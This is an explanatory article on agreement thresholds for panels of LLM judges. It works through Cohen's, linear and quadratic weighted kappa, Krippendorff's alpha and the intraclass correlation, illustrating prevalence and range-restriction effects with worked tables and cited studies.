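# Agreement thresholds for panels of LLM judges: weighted kappa, Fleiss kappa and the Landis–Koch labels

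## What an agreement gate for LLM judges is

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another model, usually against a written rubric. A judge panel is two or more LLM judges that independently score the same items with the same rubric. An agreement gate is a rule that allows the evaluator to report a claim based on the panel's scores only if a coefficient of agreement among the judges reaches a stated threshold.

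Most of the rubrics are ordinal. Their levels, here usually 1 to 5, are ordered, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Many rubrics divide quality into dimensions, such as accuracy or use of evidence, and each judge scores every dimension separately.

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on patient records from a public hospital in South Africa. A panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored the diagnoses from 1 to 5 on diagnostic accuracy, the list of alternative diagnoses, clinical reasoning and patient safety, producing more than 10,000 evaluations. Because time and money were limited, pairs of medical specialists reviewed only 300 of the 539 cases and scored one model's diagnosis for each.

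### Why evaluators use panels

Cost and speed are the usual reasons for using LLM judges instead of people. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, built an AI coach for dental hygiene students and wanted to know how good its feedback was. The people qualified to judge that feedback are dental hygiene faculty, who are in short supply and can rarely grade thousands of generated answers.

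The case for using several LLM judges instead of one goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which compared one large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel did better, showed less of the bias that a single model brings to grading, and cost less than a seventh as much.

Sometimes there is also no correct answer to grade against yet. An investment rationale is available today, but the returns that might prove it right arrive months or years later. Until then, agreement among the judges is one of the few checks an evaluator can run on the scores. Chang, Zhu and Chen designed *ValueBlindBench* for this situation, and a later section examines that gate in full.

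### Percent agreement and chance

The simplest check is percent agreement, the share of outputs to which two judges give the same score. It can mislead badly. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, Bland shows why with artificial counts for observers who answer yes or no. The same counts work for LLM judges. Suppose judges A and B score 100 outputs for accuracy, and both use only the top two levels of a five-level rubric.

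| | B gives 4 | B gives 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 4 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A gives 5 | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The judges match on 80 of the 100 outputs. If we replace B with a judge C that gives every output a 5, C matches A on all 80 outputs that A scored 5. Percent agreement is again 80%, although C cannot tell a good output from a bad one. Even a judge that assigns twenty 4s and eighty 5s at random would match A about 68% of the time.

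Chance-corrected agreement is the agreement that remains beyond what the judges' score distributions would produce if someone paired the scores at random. The best-known coefficient of this type is the one that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960 for two raters, now called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed proportion of matches and p_e is the proportion that chance would yield. For A and B, p_o is 0.80. Each judge gives a 4 to 20% of the outputs and a 5 to 80%, so by chance they would both give a 4 with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, and both give a 5 with probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. That makes p_e = 0.68, and

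κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

The judges achieved 12 of the 32 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance. For A and C, p_e and p_o are both 0.80, so kappa is zero. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means the judges agree less often than expected by chance.

Correcting for chance also matters for real judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 LLM judges with reference labels, which take the place of the second judge. One of their tests was RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs of answers in which one answer is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, matched the labels in 82.9% of pairs, but its kappa was 0.616. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them in 95.6% of pairs and had a kappa of 0.898.

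Norman and colleagues put more weight on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, where percentage agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. Chance agreement cannot explain the whole gap. With three equally common labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report values near 0.48. Much of the difference is probably due to their percentages leaving out the items that humans called ties. The RewardBench figures show the effect of the chance correction more clearly.

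Kappa in this form is unweighted, which makes it a poor fit for an ordinal rubric because it treats a 4 against a 5 as the same size of disagreement as a 1 against a 5. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend that evaluators with 1-to-5 scores use weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, or another coefficient that takes the order of the levels into account.

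One such coefficient comes from Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar who worked on the reliability of human coders. Krippendorff's alpha takes disagreement as its starting point:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o, the observed disagreement, is the average distance between scores that different judges gave to the same output. D_e, the expected disagreement, is the average distance between scores drawn at random from all the judges' scores. The evaluator chooses how to measure distance. For unordered categories, it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch; for ordered scores, it grows with the gap between them.

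In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through a small example in which two observers each sort ten items into 0 or 1 and match on six. The four mismatches give an observed disagreement, D_o, of 0.4. The observers' twenty labels include fourteen 0s and six 1s, so two labels drawn at random from them differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095, which means the observers did hardly better than chance even though they agreed on 60% of the items.

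Alpha can be computed for any number of judges and with missing scores, which is convenient when a panel has three judges and one occasionally fails to return a usable answer.

### Four kinds of agreement

An agreement gate tests only whether different judges give the same scores. An evaluator who calls a judge "reliable" may mean this, or may mean that the judge's scores match those of humans, that it gives the same score when it sees an item again, or that its scores are correct.

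Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) distinguish stability, reproducibility and accuracy in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*. Stability is a rater's consistency with itself, and accuracy is conformity to an already trusted standard. Reproducibility means that different observers with the same instructions arrive at the same data. A panel's agreement is supposed to show reproducibility, which Hayes and Krippendorff consider arguably the strongest kind of reliability and the most feasible to test.

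Self-consistency is easy to achieve and guarantees little, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless. Norman and colleagues gave judges the same pairs of answers several times. Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but it had the worst position bias of all 21 judges. When it saw each pair in both orders, the share of wins for the answer in first position was 19 percentage points away from 50%.

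Adding more LLM judges to a panel is no substitute for checking its agreement with humans. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges repeated a comparison of AI tools that medical specialists had made. The judges generally picked the same winner as the specialists but ordered the other tools differently. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and −0.067 for an ensemble of judges.

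The choice of statistic also matters. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, points out that a judge can correlate highly with human graders even when it scores far below them by a constant amount. Human graders also disagree with one another, so *BenGER* treats the reliability of their grades as the ceiling for agreement between judge and human.

A judge that agrees with humans may still be incorrect, because the humans may be wrong. In the hospital study, senior specialists reviewed both sets of diagnoses for the 20 cases in which the models and the expert panels disagreed most, and the results favored the models. If the senior specialists were right, a judge that graded by the original panels' answers would have marked down some correct diagnoses. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) decline to treat experts as ground truth because an investment committee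 cannot see future returns either.

Agreement between judges is still worth checking before publishing a ranking. If two judges give unrelated scores to the same outputs, a ranking built on those scores depends on which judge the evaluator used. But high agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because, as DeShong and colleagues say, judges can agree and still be wrong, for instance when they share a bias. The last step of their procedure is a comparison with dental hygiene experts, which they propose but have not carried out.

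### Labels and gates

Evaluators do two rather different things with an agreement coefficient once they have it.

Evaluators commonly compute an agreement statistic and then describe it, usually with a label from the scale that the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, which runs from "poor" to "almost perfect". For example, in *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how severe language models' errors are, two LLM judges scored 60,568 records on a nine-level scale. Their weighted kappa was 0.285 or 0.374, depending on the weights. *ERRORQUAKE* calls these values "fair" and "fair–moderate", notes that they fall below what it describes as the typical target of 0.6 for high-stakes evaluation, and offers two explanations for the shortfall. But neither the evaluator nor the reader can tell from a word like "fair" whether to use the scores.

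The alternative is to write down the coefficient, the threshold and the consequence before anyone sees the scores. Chang and colleagues do this and name Krippendorff as their model. The result is a chain that runs in one direction:

scores → coefficient → threshold → decision

An evaluator using judges A and B might write beforehand: "We will compute kappa on the accuracy scores. If it is below 0.40, we will not rank the models on accuracy." Kappa comes out at 0.375, so the evaluator does not publish the ranking. An evaluator with the same scores and no rule would look up 0.375, find that Landis and Koch call it "fair", and could publish the ranking with that word beside it. Both evaluators have the same evidence about the judges, but only the first decided in advance what to do if kappa was low.

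Every part of an agreement gate must be defined precisely, including how the coefficient is calculated. Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 recent papers on LLM judges and found that evaluators rarely state how they handled ties, invalid outputs and abstentions. The coefficient also depends on how results are averaged. In one of their examples, a rubric has one easy, common criterion with a kappa of 0.9 and one hard, rare criterion with a kappa of 0.2. Kappa is about 0.85 when all the decisions are pooled, but 0.55 when it is calculated for each criterion and then averaged. With a threshold of 0.6, the panel would pass on the first calculation and fail on the second, so "kappa of at least 0.6" is not enough to determine whether it passes.

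The threshold matters just as much. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five observers whose ratings of the tone of 40 newspaper articles had an alpha of 0.76. That is enough for a study that requires 0.70, but not for one that requires 0.80. The appropriate threshold can't be determined from the ratings alone, because it depends on how the evaluator means to use them and how serious an error would be.

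If agreement falls below the threshold, an evaluator can withhold the claim, publish it with a stated qualification, or report the disagreement as a finding about the rubric. DeShong and colleagues use their rules to drop judges. They keep a local judge only if, on at least four of seven metrics, they cannot distinguish its agreement with the commercial judges from the commercial judges' agreement with each other. An evaluator can also apply a gate to each dimension separately. If the panel passes on accuracy but fails on use of evidence, the evaluator can publish only the accuracy ranking.

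## How weighted kappa scores disagreement on a five-level scale

To give partial credit for near misses, the weighted kappa that Cohen published in 1968 attaches an agreement weight between 0 and 1 to every possible pair of scores. Identical scores have a weight of 1, and the weight shrinks as the gap between the scores grows. The formula for kappa keeps its shape, with average weights in place of the proportions of matches:

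κ_w = (p_o(w) − p_e(w)) / (1 − p_e(w))

Here p_o(w) is the average weight over the outputs both judges scored, and p_e(w) is the average weight expected from pairing their scores at random.

The evaluator can choose any weights, but two sets are standard. On a scale with n levels, the linear weight for scores i and j is 1 − |i − j|/(n − 1), and the quadratic weight is 1 − (i − j)²/(n − 1)². For five levels that gives:

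| Gap between the two scores | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.75 | 0.4375 | 0 |

An equivalent form uses penalties instead of credits, and it is usually easier to work with:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

Linear kappa penalizes each disagreement by the gap between the two judges' scores, and quadratic kappa by the square of that gap. Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but it estimates chance disagreement by pairing scores from the judges' pooled scores, while weighted kappa pairs one judge's scores with the other's.

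### What partial credit does to kappa

Partial credit can leave kappa unchanged, because it also raises the agreement expected by chance. Take the two judges from the previous section who used only 4s and 5s. With linear weights, their average credit rises from 0.80 to 0.95, but the credit expected by chance rises from 0.68 to 0.92, so kappa stays at 0.03/0.08 = 0.375. With quadratic weights, kappa is 0.0075/0.02, which is also 0.375. Every disagreement between these judges, whether observed or expected by chance, is one point wide, so each weighting scheme gives all of them the same partial credit.

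The choice between linear and quadratic weights starts to affect kappa when random pairing would produce wider gaps than the judges do. Suppose two judges never differ by more than one point, but use enough of the scale that random pairing would sometimes put them two or more points apart. Their average observed penalty is the same under both schemes, because the square of 1 is 1. The chance penalty is larger under quadratic weights, because a two-point gap counts as 4 instead of 2. Quadratic kappa is therefore higher than linear kappa, as Warrens (2012) proved for tables of this kind in *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa*.

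The order can also be reversed, with quadratic kappa the lowest. Suppose two judges each use all five levels equally often and match on 90 of 100 outputs. On five of the other ten, the first judge gives a 1 and the second a 5, and on the remaining five the scores are swapped. Unweighted kappa is 0.875, linear kappa is 0.75 and quadratic kappa is 0.60. Quadratic weights penalize small disagreements lightly and large ones heavily, and they give higher values in practice mainly because most disagreements between competent judges are small.

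### Quadratic kappa as a correlation

Quadratic kappa has a second formula that needs no table of weights. Let x and y be the two judges' scores, with means x̄ and ȳ, variances s_x² and s_y², and covariance s_xy, all computed by dividing by the number of outputs. The average squared gap between the judges is

s_x² + s_y² − 2s_xy + (x̄ − ȳ)²

Pairing the scores at random leaves each judge's mean and variance alone but removes the covariance, so the squared gap expected by chance is

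s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²

Subtracting the ratio of the two from 1 gives

κ_q = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

This is also the formula for the concordance correlation coefficient, which Lawrence Lin introduced in 1989 to check whether two measuring methods give the same readings. Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that quadratic kappa can be interpreted as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs rather than from differences between judges or from noise. For large samples, it matches the version of the ICC that counts a difference in the judges' averages as disagreement. Other versions ignore that difference, so "the ICC" alone doesn't identify which coefficient was used.

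The relation to the ordinary Pearson correlation, r, is just as direct:

κ_q = r × 2s_x s_y / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

The factor after r is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the judges have the same mean and the same spread. Quadratic kappa has no term for exact matches. It is high when the judges' scores rise and fall together, and it drops if one judge is stricter or uses more of the scale than the other.

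How much this matters with real raters can be seen in de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*. They reanalyzed a 1967 dataset in which seven pathologists sorted 118 biopsies of the cervix into five categories, from negative to invasive carcinoma. Seven pathologists make 21 pairs. In every pair, unweighted kappa was lowest, linear kappa came next and quadratic kappa was highest. Three of the pairs show the range:

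| Pathologists | Mean scores | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | 2.55 and 2.35 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 1 and 5 | 2.63 and 2.65 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 5 and 6 | 2.65 and 1.76 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Pathologists 1 and 5 gave nearly the same average score, and their quadratic kappa is almost equal to their Pearson correlation. Pathologist 6 scored 0.89 points lower than pathologist 5 on average, which lowers that pair's quadratic kappa to 0.17 below their correlation.

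With a threshold of 0.60 for each pair, the same biopsies and diagnoses would have given one passing pair on unweighted kappa, seven on linear kappa, fifteen on quadratic kappa and twenty on the Pearson correlation.

The gap between linear and quadratic kappa also appears outside the pathologists' ratings. De Raadt and colleagues simulated pairs of raters who scored 200 items on five levels, with 10,000 runs for each of the four combinations of equal or unequal means and equal or unequal spreads. When the underlying correlation was 0.80, linear and quadratic kappa differed by more than 0.10 in all 40,000 runs. When it was 0.40, they were within 0.10 of each other in only 14% to 31% of runs.

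### Judges who are always one point apart

The difference between the coefficients is easier to see in an extreme case. Suppose judge A gives the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and judge B always scores one point higher. The judges never give an output the same score, but they rank the outputs in the same order.

Chance would produce some matches. A and B both use levels 2, 3 and 4, each a quarter of the time, so random pairs would match with probability 3 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Unweighted kappa is therefore

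κ = (0 − 0.1875) / (1 − 0.1875) = −0.23

For the weighted versions, the observed gap is always 1, and so is the observed squared gap. Random pairs of A's and B's scores have an average gap of 1.5 and an average squared gap of 3.5. That gives

κ_linear = 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33

κ_quadratic = 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71

The moment formula gives the same value. Each judge's scores have a variance of 1.25, the covariance between the two judges is also 1.25, and their means differ by 1, so quadratic kappa is 2.5/(2.5 + 1) = 0.71. The Pearson correlation is 1.

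An evaluator who requires a kappa of at least 0.60 would accept these judges with quadratic weights but reject them with linear weights. With unweighted kappa, the evaluator would conclude that the judges agree less often than expected by chance. Evaluators therefore have to specify the weights as well as the threshold.

Whether 0.71 overstates the judges' agreement depends on the claim being made. If both judges score every output of every model, they rank the models identically, because B adds one point to every model's average. A low coefficient would then lead the evaluator to reject a ranking on which the judges agree completely. But if the claim is that the model scores at least 3 on average, the judges disagree, since A's average is 2.5 and B's is 3.5. The one-point difference can also affect a ranking if A scores some models and B scores others.

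Quadratic kappa penalizes a constant offset between two judges, and the penalty grows quickly as the offset widens. If judge A used the scores 1, 2 and 3 equally often and judge B always scored two points higher, quadratic kappa would be 0.25 and linear kappa would be zero.

### Matches that leave quadratic kappa unchanged

Conversely, judges can match on more and more outputs without any change in quadratic kappa. *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) shows this for scales with an odd number of levels. On a scale of 1 to 5, if one judge gives 1 as often as 5, and 2 as often as 4, the number of outputs that both judges score 3 has no effect on quadratic kappa.

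The moment formula gives a short proof, and a slightly more general one, since all it needs is that one judge's mean is 3. Let that judge's scores be x. Then s_x² is simply the average of (x − 3)². The rest of the denominator, s_y² + (3 − ȳ)², is the average of (y − 3)². Multiplying everything by the number of outputs gives

κ_q = 1 − Σ(x − y)² / [Σ(x − 3)² + Σ(y − 3)²]

An output that both judges score 3 adds zero to each of the three sums. It also leaves the first judge's mean at 3, so the evaluator can add as many such outputs as they like.

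Take four outputs with the score pairs (2,1), (2,2), (4,4) and (4,5). The squared gaps add up to 2, and the two sums in the denominator are 4 and 10, so quadratic kappa is 1 − 2/14 = 0.857. Here is what happens as outputs with the pair (3,3) join them:

| Outputs added with scores (3,3) | Exact agreement | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.857 |
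| 4 | 75% | 0.636 | 0.750 | 0.857 |
| 96 | 98% | 0.744 | 0.797 | 0.857 |

Warrens gives a similar example with 30 items. Adding ten items that both raters place in the middle category raises exact agreement from 40% to 55% and linear kappa from 0.545 to 0.593, while quadratic kappa stays at 0.775. He considers this insensitivity a serious fault in a measure of agreement and recommends linear weights to anyone who wants to report a single number.

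The same proof works for scores other than 3. If one judge's average is exactly 4, outputs that both judges score 4 drop out in the same way. This case is probably more relevant to LLM judges, which often give most outputs high scores. An average will rarely be a whole number, but matches far from the judges' averages still raise quadratic kappa a lot, while matches close to them have little effect.

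This is less clearly a fault than the word "paradoxical" suggests. When both judges consider an output average, their agreement is little evidence that they can tell good outputs from bad ones. In another of Warrens's tables, two raters match on 34 of 60 items, 22 of them in the middle category, yet quadratic kappa is exactly zero, while linear kappa is 0.256 and unweighted kappa is 0.402. When the first rater gives a 1, the second gives a 1 twice, a 2 once, a 4 once and a 5 three times. The second rater's scores have the same distribution when the first gives a 5. The raters agree quite well about which items are middling, but not at all about which of the others are good and which are bad. Zero therefore seems reasonable if the scores are used for ranking, but it is much too low if they are used to claim how many outputs deserve a 3.

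### How the number of levels matters

A kappa of 0.60 on five levels doesn't mean the same as 0.60 on nine. In *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, Brenner and Kliebsch (1996) found that quadratic kappa tends to increase with the number of levels under a wide range of conditions, while linear kappa appears less sensitive.

In a simple model, two judges form continuous impressions of quality, normally distributed with a correlation of 0.80, and then round them to a level on the rubric. With two levels split at the median, unweighted, linear and quadratic kappa all equal 0.59. As the levels become very fine and evenly spaced, quadratic kappa approaches 0.80 because rounding removes less of the original correlation. Linear kappa approaches 0.55, close to its two-level value. Unweighted kappa falls toward zero because two judges hardly ever pick the same level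 out of hundreds.

The same thing happens with essay scores. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, trained scoring models on essays that two people had graded. In one version of the data, an essay's score was the higher of the two grades, and in another it was their sum, which has about twice the range. Quadratic kappa between model and human scores was higher with the sum on all six essay prompts, by 0.02 to 0.06. Unweighted kappa was lower on all six, by 0.09 to 0.21. Linear kappa changed by no more than about 0.05, falling on five prompts and rising on one. Adding two grades also averages out some of the graders' errors and gives the model a better target, so the longer scale doesn't explain all of the rise in quadratic kappa. On one prompt, the rise from 0.682 to 0.702 took quadratic kappa past the 0.70 threshold that essay-scoring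 programs commonly use.

*ERRORQUAKE* reports low agreement on a nine-level scale that runs from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. Linear weighted kappa was 0.285 and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.374. One explanation the paper gives is that the nine-level scale has low chance agreement, which lowers kappa.

That explanation doesn't work, because lower chance agreement raises kappa when observed agreement stays the same. If two judges match half the time, kappa is 0.29 when chance agreement is 0.30 and 0.44 when it is 0.10. A longer scale makes exact matches rarer, which lowers unweighted kappa, but both reported coefficients count near misses as partial agreement. Given Brenner and Kliebsch's result, nine levels should, if anything, have raised quadratic kappa.

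In *ERRORQUAKE*, the intraclass correlation for a single judge was also 0.374, as the algebra in this section predicts for such a large sample. Because this coefficient is based on variances, the match is evidence that the kappa value isn't a quirk of its chance correction. When three human experts used the same nine-level scale on 519 items, quadratic kappa for each pair was 0.65 or 0.66, which shows that people can reach much higher agreement with nine levels. The comparison isn't quite fair to the LLM judges, because the experts' items were sampled to cover the whole range of severity, which tends to raise kappa.

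The judges are a more likely cause. *ERRORQUAKE* drew two judges for each record from a pool of eight models that differed significantly in leniency. When the pairing changes from record to record, these differences look like random noise in the scores and reduce the covariance. The judges also exaggerated some errors. In an audit of 340 items, a third of the verdicts of 2.0 were too severe, compared with 14% for the human experts.

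When agreement on a nine-level scale is poor, merging levels can make exact matches more common, but it can also discard the distinctions that the evaluator set out to measure. *ERRORQUAKE* tested how merging affected its main result, an ordering of models by how heavily their errors lean toward the severe end of the scale. The plan required a rank correlation above 0.85 with the original ordering. The correlation was 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five.

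### An experiment with three grading scales

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how the scale affects LLM judges. Twelve graduate students and six language models each scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students used the scales in random order. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, and covered tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether a text is toxic and how good a summary is. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which much stronger models have since replaced.

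To compare people with models, Li and colleagues averaged the twelve students' scores and the six models' scores for each item, then computed an intraclass correlation between the two sets of averages. They used the version that penalizes a difference in means, so the results are closely related to quadratic kappa. They also calculated each panel's reliability separately.

| Scale | Students with models | Among students | Among models |
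|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Agreement between students and models was highest on the 0–5 scale, both overall and on four of the six benchmarks. Its lead over the 0–100 scale was only 0.013, which is weak evidence of a difference because, with 150 items, an intraclass correlation of about 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The 0–10 scale had the lowest agreement on five benchmarks and the highest on the sixth, MT-Bench. This ordering doesn't fit the idea that models find finer scales harder to use as people do, since 0–100 should then have come last.

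Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale to separate the effect of the numerical range from the effect of rounding. A rater could give 3.5 out of 5 as easily as 7 out of 10. The experiment therefore didn't test how many levels a rubric should have. Its results neither confirm nor contradict Brenner and Kliebsch, and they don't show that five whole-number levels are better than ten.

The last column of the table matters for an agreement gate, and it barely changes. However, reliability varied widely between tasks, which the overall figures don't show. On the 0–5 scale, the models' panel reliability was above 0.95 for sentence similarity, toxicity and moral choices, but 0.632 for open-ended answers on MT-Bench and 0.573 for summaries. The students stayed at about 0.90 or higher on both. Changing the scale also changed individual models' scores most on open-ended tasks. When Li and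 colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales, the average intraclass correlation was 0.949 for toxicity but only 0.740 for MT-Bench. An evaluator who calibrates a gate on one scale and runs the judges on another may be testing noticeably different scores.

### Linear or quadratic weights

Criticism of quadratic weights goes back at least to 1993, when Graham and Jackson argued that quadratic kappa tends to behave like a measure of association instead of agreement. They showed that it can be high when exact agreement is low and does not always change when exact agreement does. The constant offset and the added 3s are examples of these two problems. De Raadt and colleagues found the same tendency in their data, where quadratic kappa correlated very highly with the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients.

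Linear kappa can be interpreted in terms of pass marks, which suits rubrics well. A five-level scale has four possible pass marks, such as between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 3. The gap between two scores is the number of pass marks that separate them. Each pass mark gives an ordinary kappa when every score is treated as either a pass or a fail, and linear kappa is a weighted average of these four kappas. Warrens credits the underlying decomposition to Vanbelle and Albert.

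In the constant-offset example, kappa is 0.5 for each of the two middle lines and zero for the two outer lines, because B never gives a 1 and A never gives a 5. The weights are the denominators of the four kappas: 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The weighted average is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, which matches the linear kappa calculated earlier. An evaluator who knows the pass mark in advance can compute kappa for that line alone.

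There are good reasons to choose quadratic weights when the scores will be used to compare models. A ranking by average score depends on whether the judges' scores move together, which quadratic kappa measures through their covariance. Large disagreements deserve a heavy penalty because one of them can move an average as much as several small ones. Quadratic kappa is also related to the intraclass correlation, so an evaluator can compare the result with studies that report reliability in that form. And because quadratic kappa is by far the more common of the two, a threshold borrowed from earlier work was probably set for it. Applying that threshold to linear kappa makes the standard considerably stricter than intended.

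De Raadt and colleagues propose a third option for ordinal scores, replacing weighted kappa with the Pearson correlation, because nobody disputes its use, every statistics program includes it, and it usually leads to the same conclusion as quadratic kappa. But they count conclusions as the same if the two coefficients are within 0.10 of each other, and a much smaller difference can decide whether a panel passes an agreement threshold. Even by their standard, the coefficients led to different conclusions for 6 of the 21 pairs of pathologists, mostly where one pathologist was stricter than the other. If one judge always scores a point higher than the other, their Pearson correlation is 1. That is fine for a ranking in which both judges score everything, but it would be a poor basis for publishing the scores themselves.

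Linear weights, quadratic weights and the Pearson correlation all treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not be true of an ordinal rubric. In a medical rubric where 2 means "unsafe" and 3 means "safe but incomplete", a disagreement between 2 and 3 is probably worse than one between 4 and 5. Cohen's formula lets the evaluator set weights that reflect this. Critics such as Soeken and Prescott (1986) regarded that freedom as a reason to avoid weighted kappa, because any particular set of weights is hard to justify and the choice can distort the result. Their objection also applies to the standard linear and quadratic weights, since choosing those needs justification too.

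Quadratic weights are the better default for a ranking based on average scores, provided the evaluator also reports each judge's mean so that readers can see any offset. If the claim concerns a pass mark, kappa computed on pass/fail results at that mark is more informative than either weighted version. Linear weights are sensible when the evaluator will publish the scores for others to use and cannot know which cutoffs those users will apply.

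## How the mix of items raises or lowers kappa

Two judges can give the same score to nine outputs in ten and still have a kappa below zero. This happens when nearly all the outputs receive the same score, and statisticians call it the prevalence effect. Suppose judges A and B score 100 outputs on a five-level rubric and use only the top two levels:

| | B gives 4 | B gives 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
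| A gives 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A gives 5 | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The judges match on 90% of the outputs and are never more than one point apart. But each of them gives a 5 to 95% of the outputs, so random pairing would produce matches with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is therefore

κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

Krippendorff's alpha is also −0.05. If the judges had instead agreed on a score of 4 for 45 items and a score of 5 for another 45, with the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

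Linear and quadratic kappa are also −0.05, even though the scores in all ten disagreements are only one point apart. As in the earlier example with only 4s and 5s, every mismatch carries the same penalty, so the weights cancel out. When judges use only two levels, kappa does not depend on the distance between those levels, so it would be the same if they had used 1 and 5 instead of 4 and 5.

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) made the problem well known in medical research. It described two paradoxes, which Gwet (2015) restates in *On Krippendorff’s Alpha Coefficient*. The first, shown in the table, is that high chance agreement can turn a high percent agreement into a low kappa. The second is that kappa can be higher when the two raters' totals differ than when they are similar. If all ten disagreements went the same way, with A giving every output a 5 and B giving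 ten of them a 4, kappa would rise from −0.05 to 0, even though A would no longer be distinguishing between outputs. Hayes and Krippendorff object to Cohen's kappa partly because it lowers the score when observers agree on how often to use each category. Alpha pools the judges' scores and stays at −0.05 in both cases.

### Adding ten bad answers

Now suppose the evaluator adds ten obviously terrible outputs, and both judges give each a 1. The scores for the original 100 outputs don't change.

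| Bad answers added | Exact agreement | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Exact agreement barely changes, but quadratic weighted kappa rises from slightly worse than chance to nearly perfect. One bad answer among the items is enough to raise it above a threshold of 0.70.

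The change comes almost entirely from the disagreement expected by chance. With ten bad answers, the judges' average squared gap falls only from 0.10 to 0.091. But pairing scores at random now sometimes matches a 1 with a 5, which counts as 16 under quadratic weights, so the squared gap expected by chance rises from 0.095 to 2.67. Quadratic kappa is therefore 1 − 0.091/2.67 = 0.97. Linear kappa rises less because the same random pair counts as only 4, and unweighted kappa rises least because it counts as 1.

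A kappa of 0.97 correctly shows that the judges can tell terrible answers from good ones, and that difference accounts for most of the variation in quality in a set that contains both. But it isn't evidence that they can tell a 4 from a 5, which an evaluator needs to know before ranking several strong models.

### Range restriction

The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever one set of outputs varies more in quality than another. Statisticians attribute the lower agreement in the less varied set to range restriction.

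A simple model shows how large it can be. Suppose each judge's score is the output's true quality plus an independent error, and ignore rounding to whole levels. If quality has variance V and each judge's errors have variance E, the correlation between the judges is

r = V / (V + E)

The judges have the same mean and spread in this model, so quadratic kappa would be about equal to r, the correlation between their scores. Let the error variance E be 0.25, so that a typical error is half a point. If the standard deviation of quality is one point, r is 0.80. It drops to 0.50 when the standard deviation is half a point and to 0.20 when the standard deviation is a quarter of a point. The size of the judges' errors and the typical gap between their scores are the same in all three cases.

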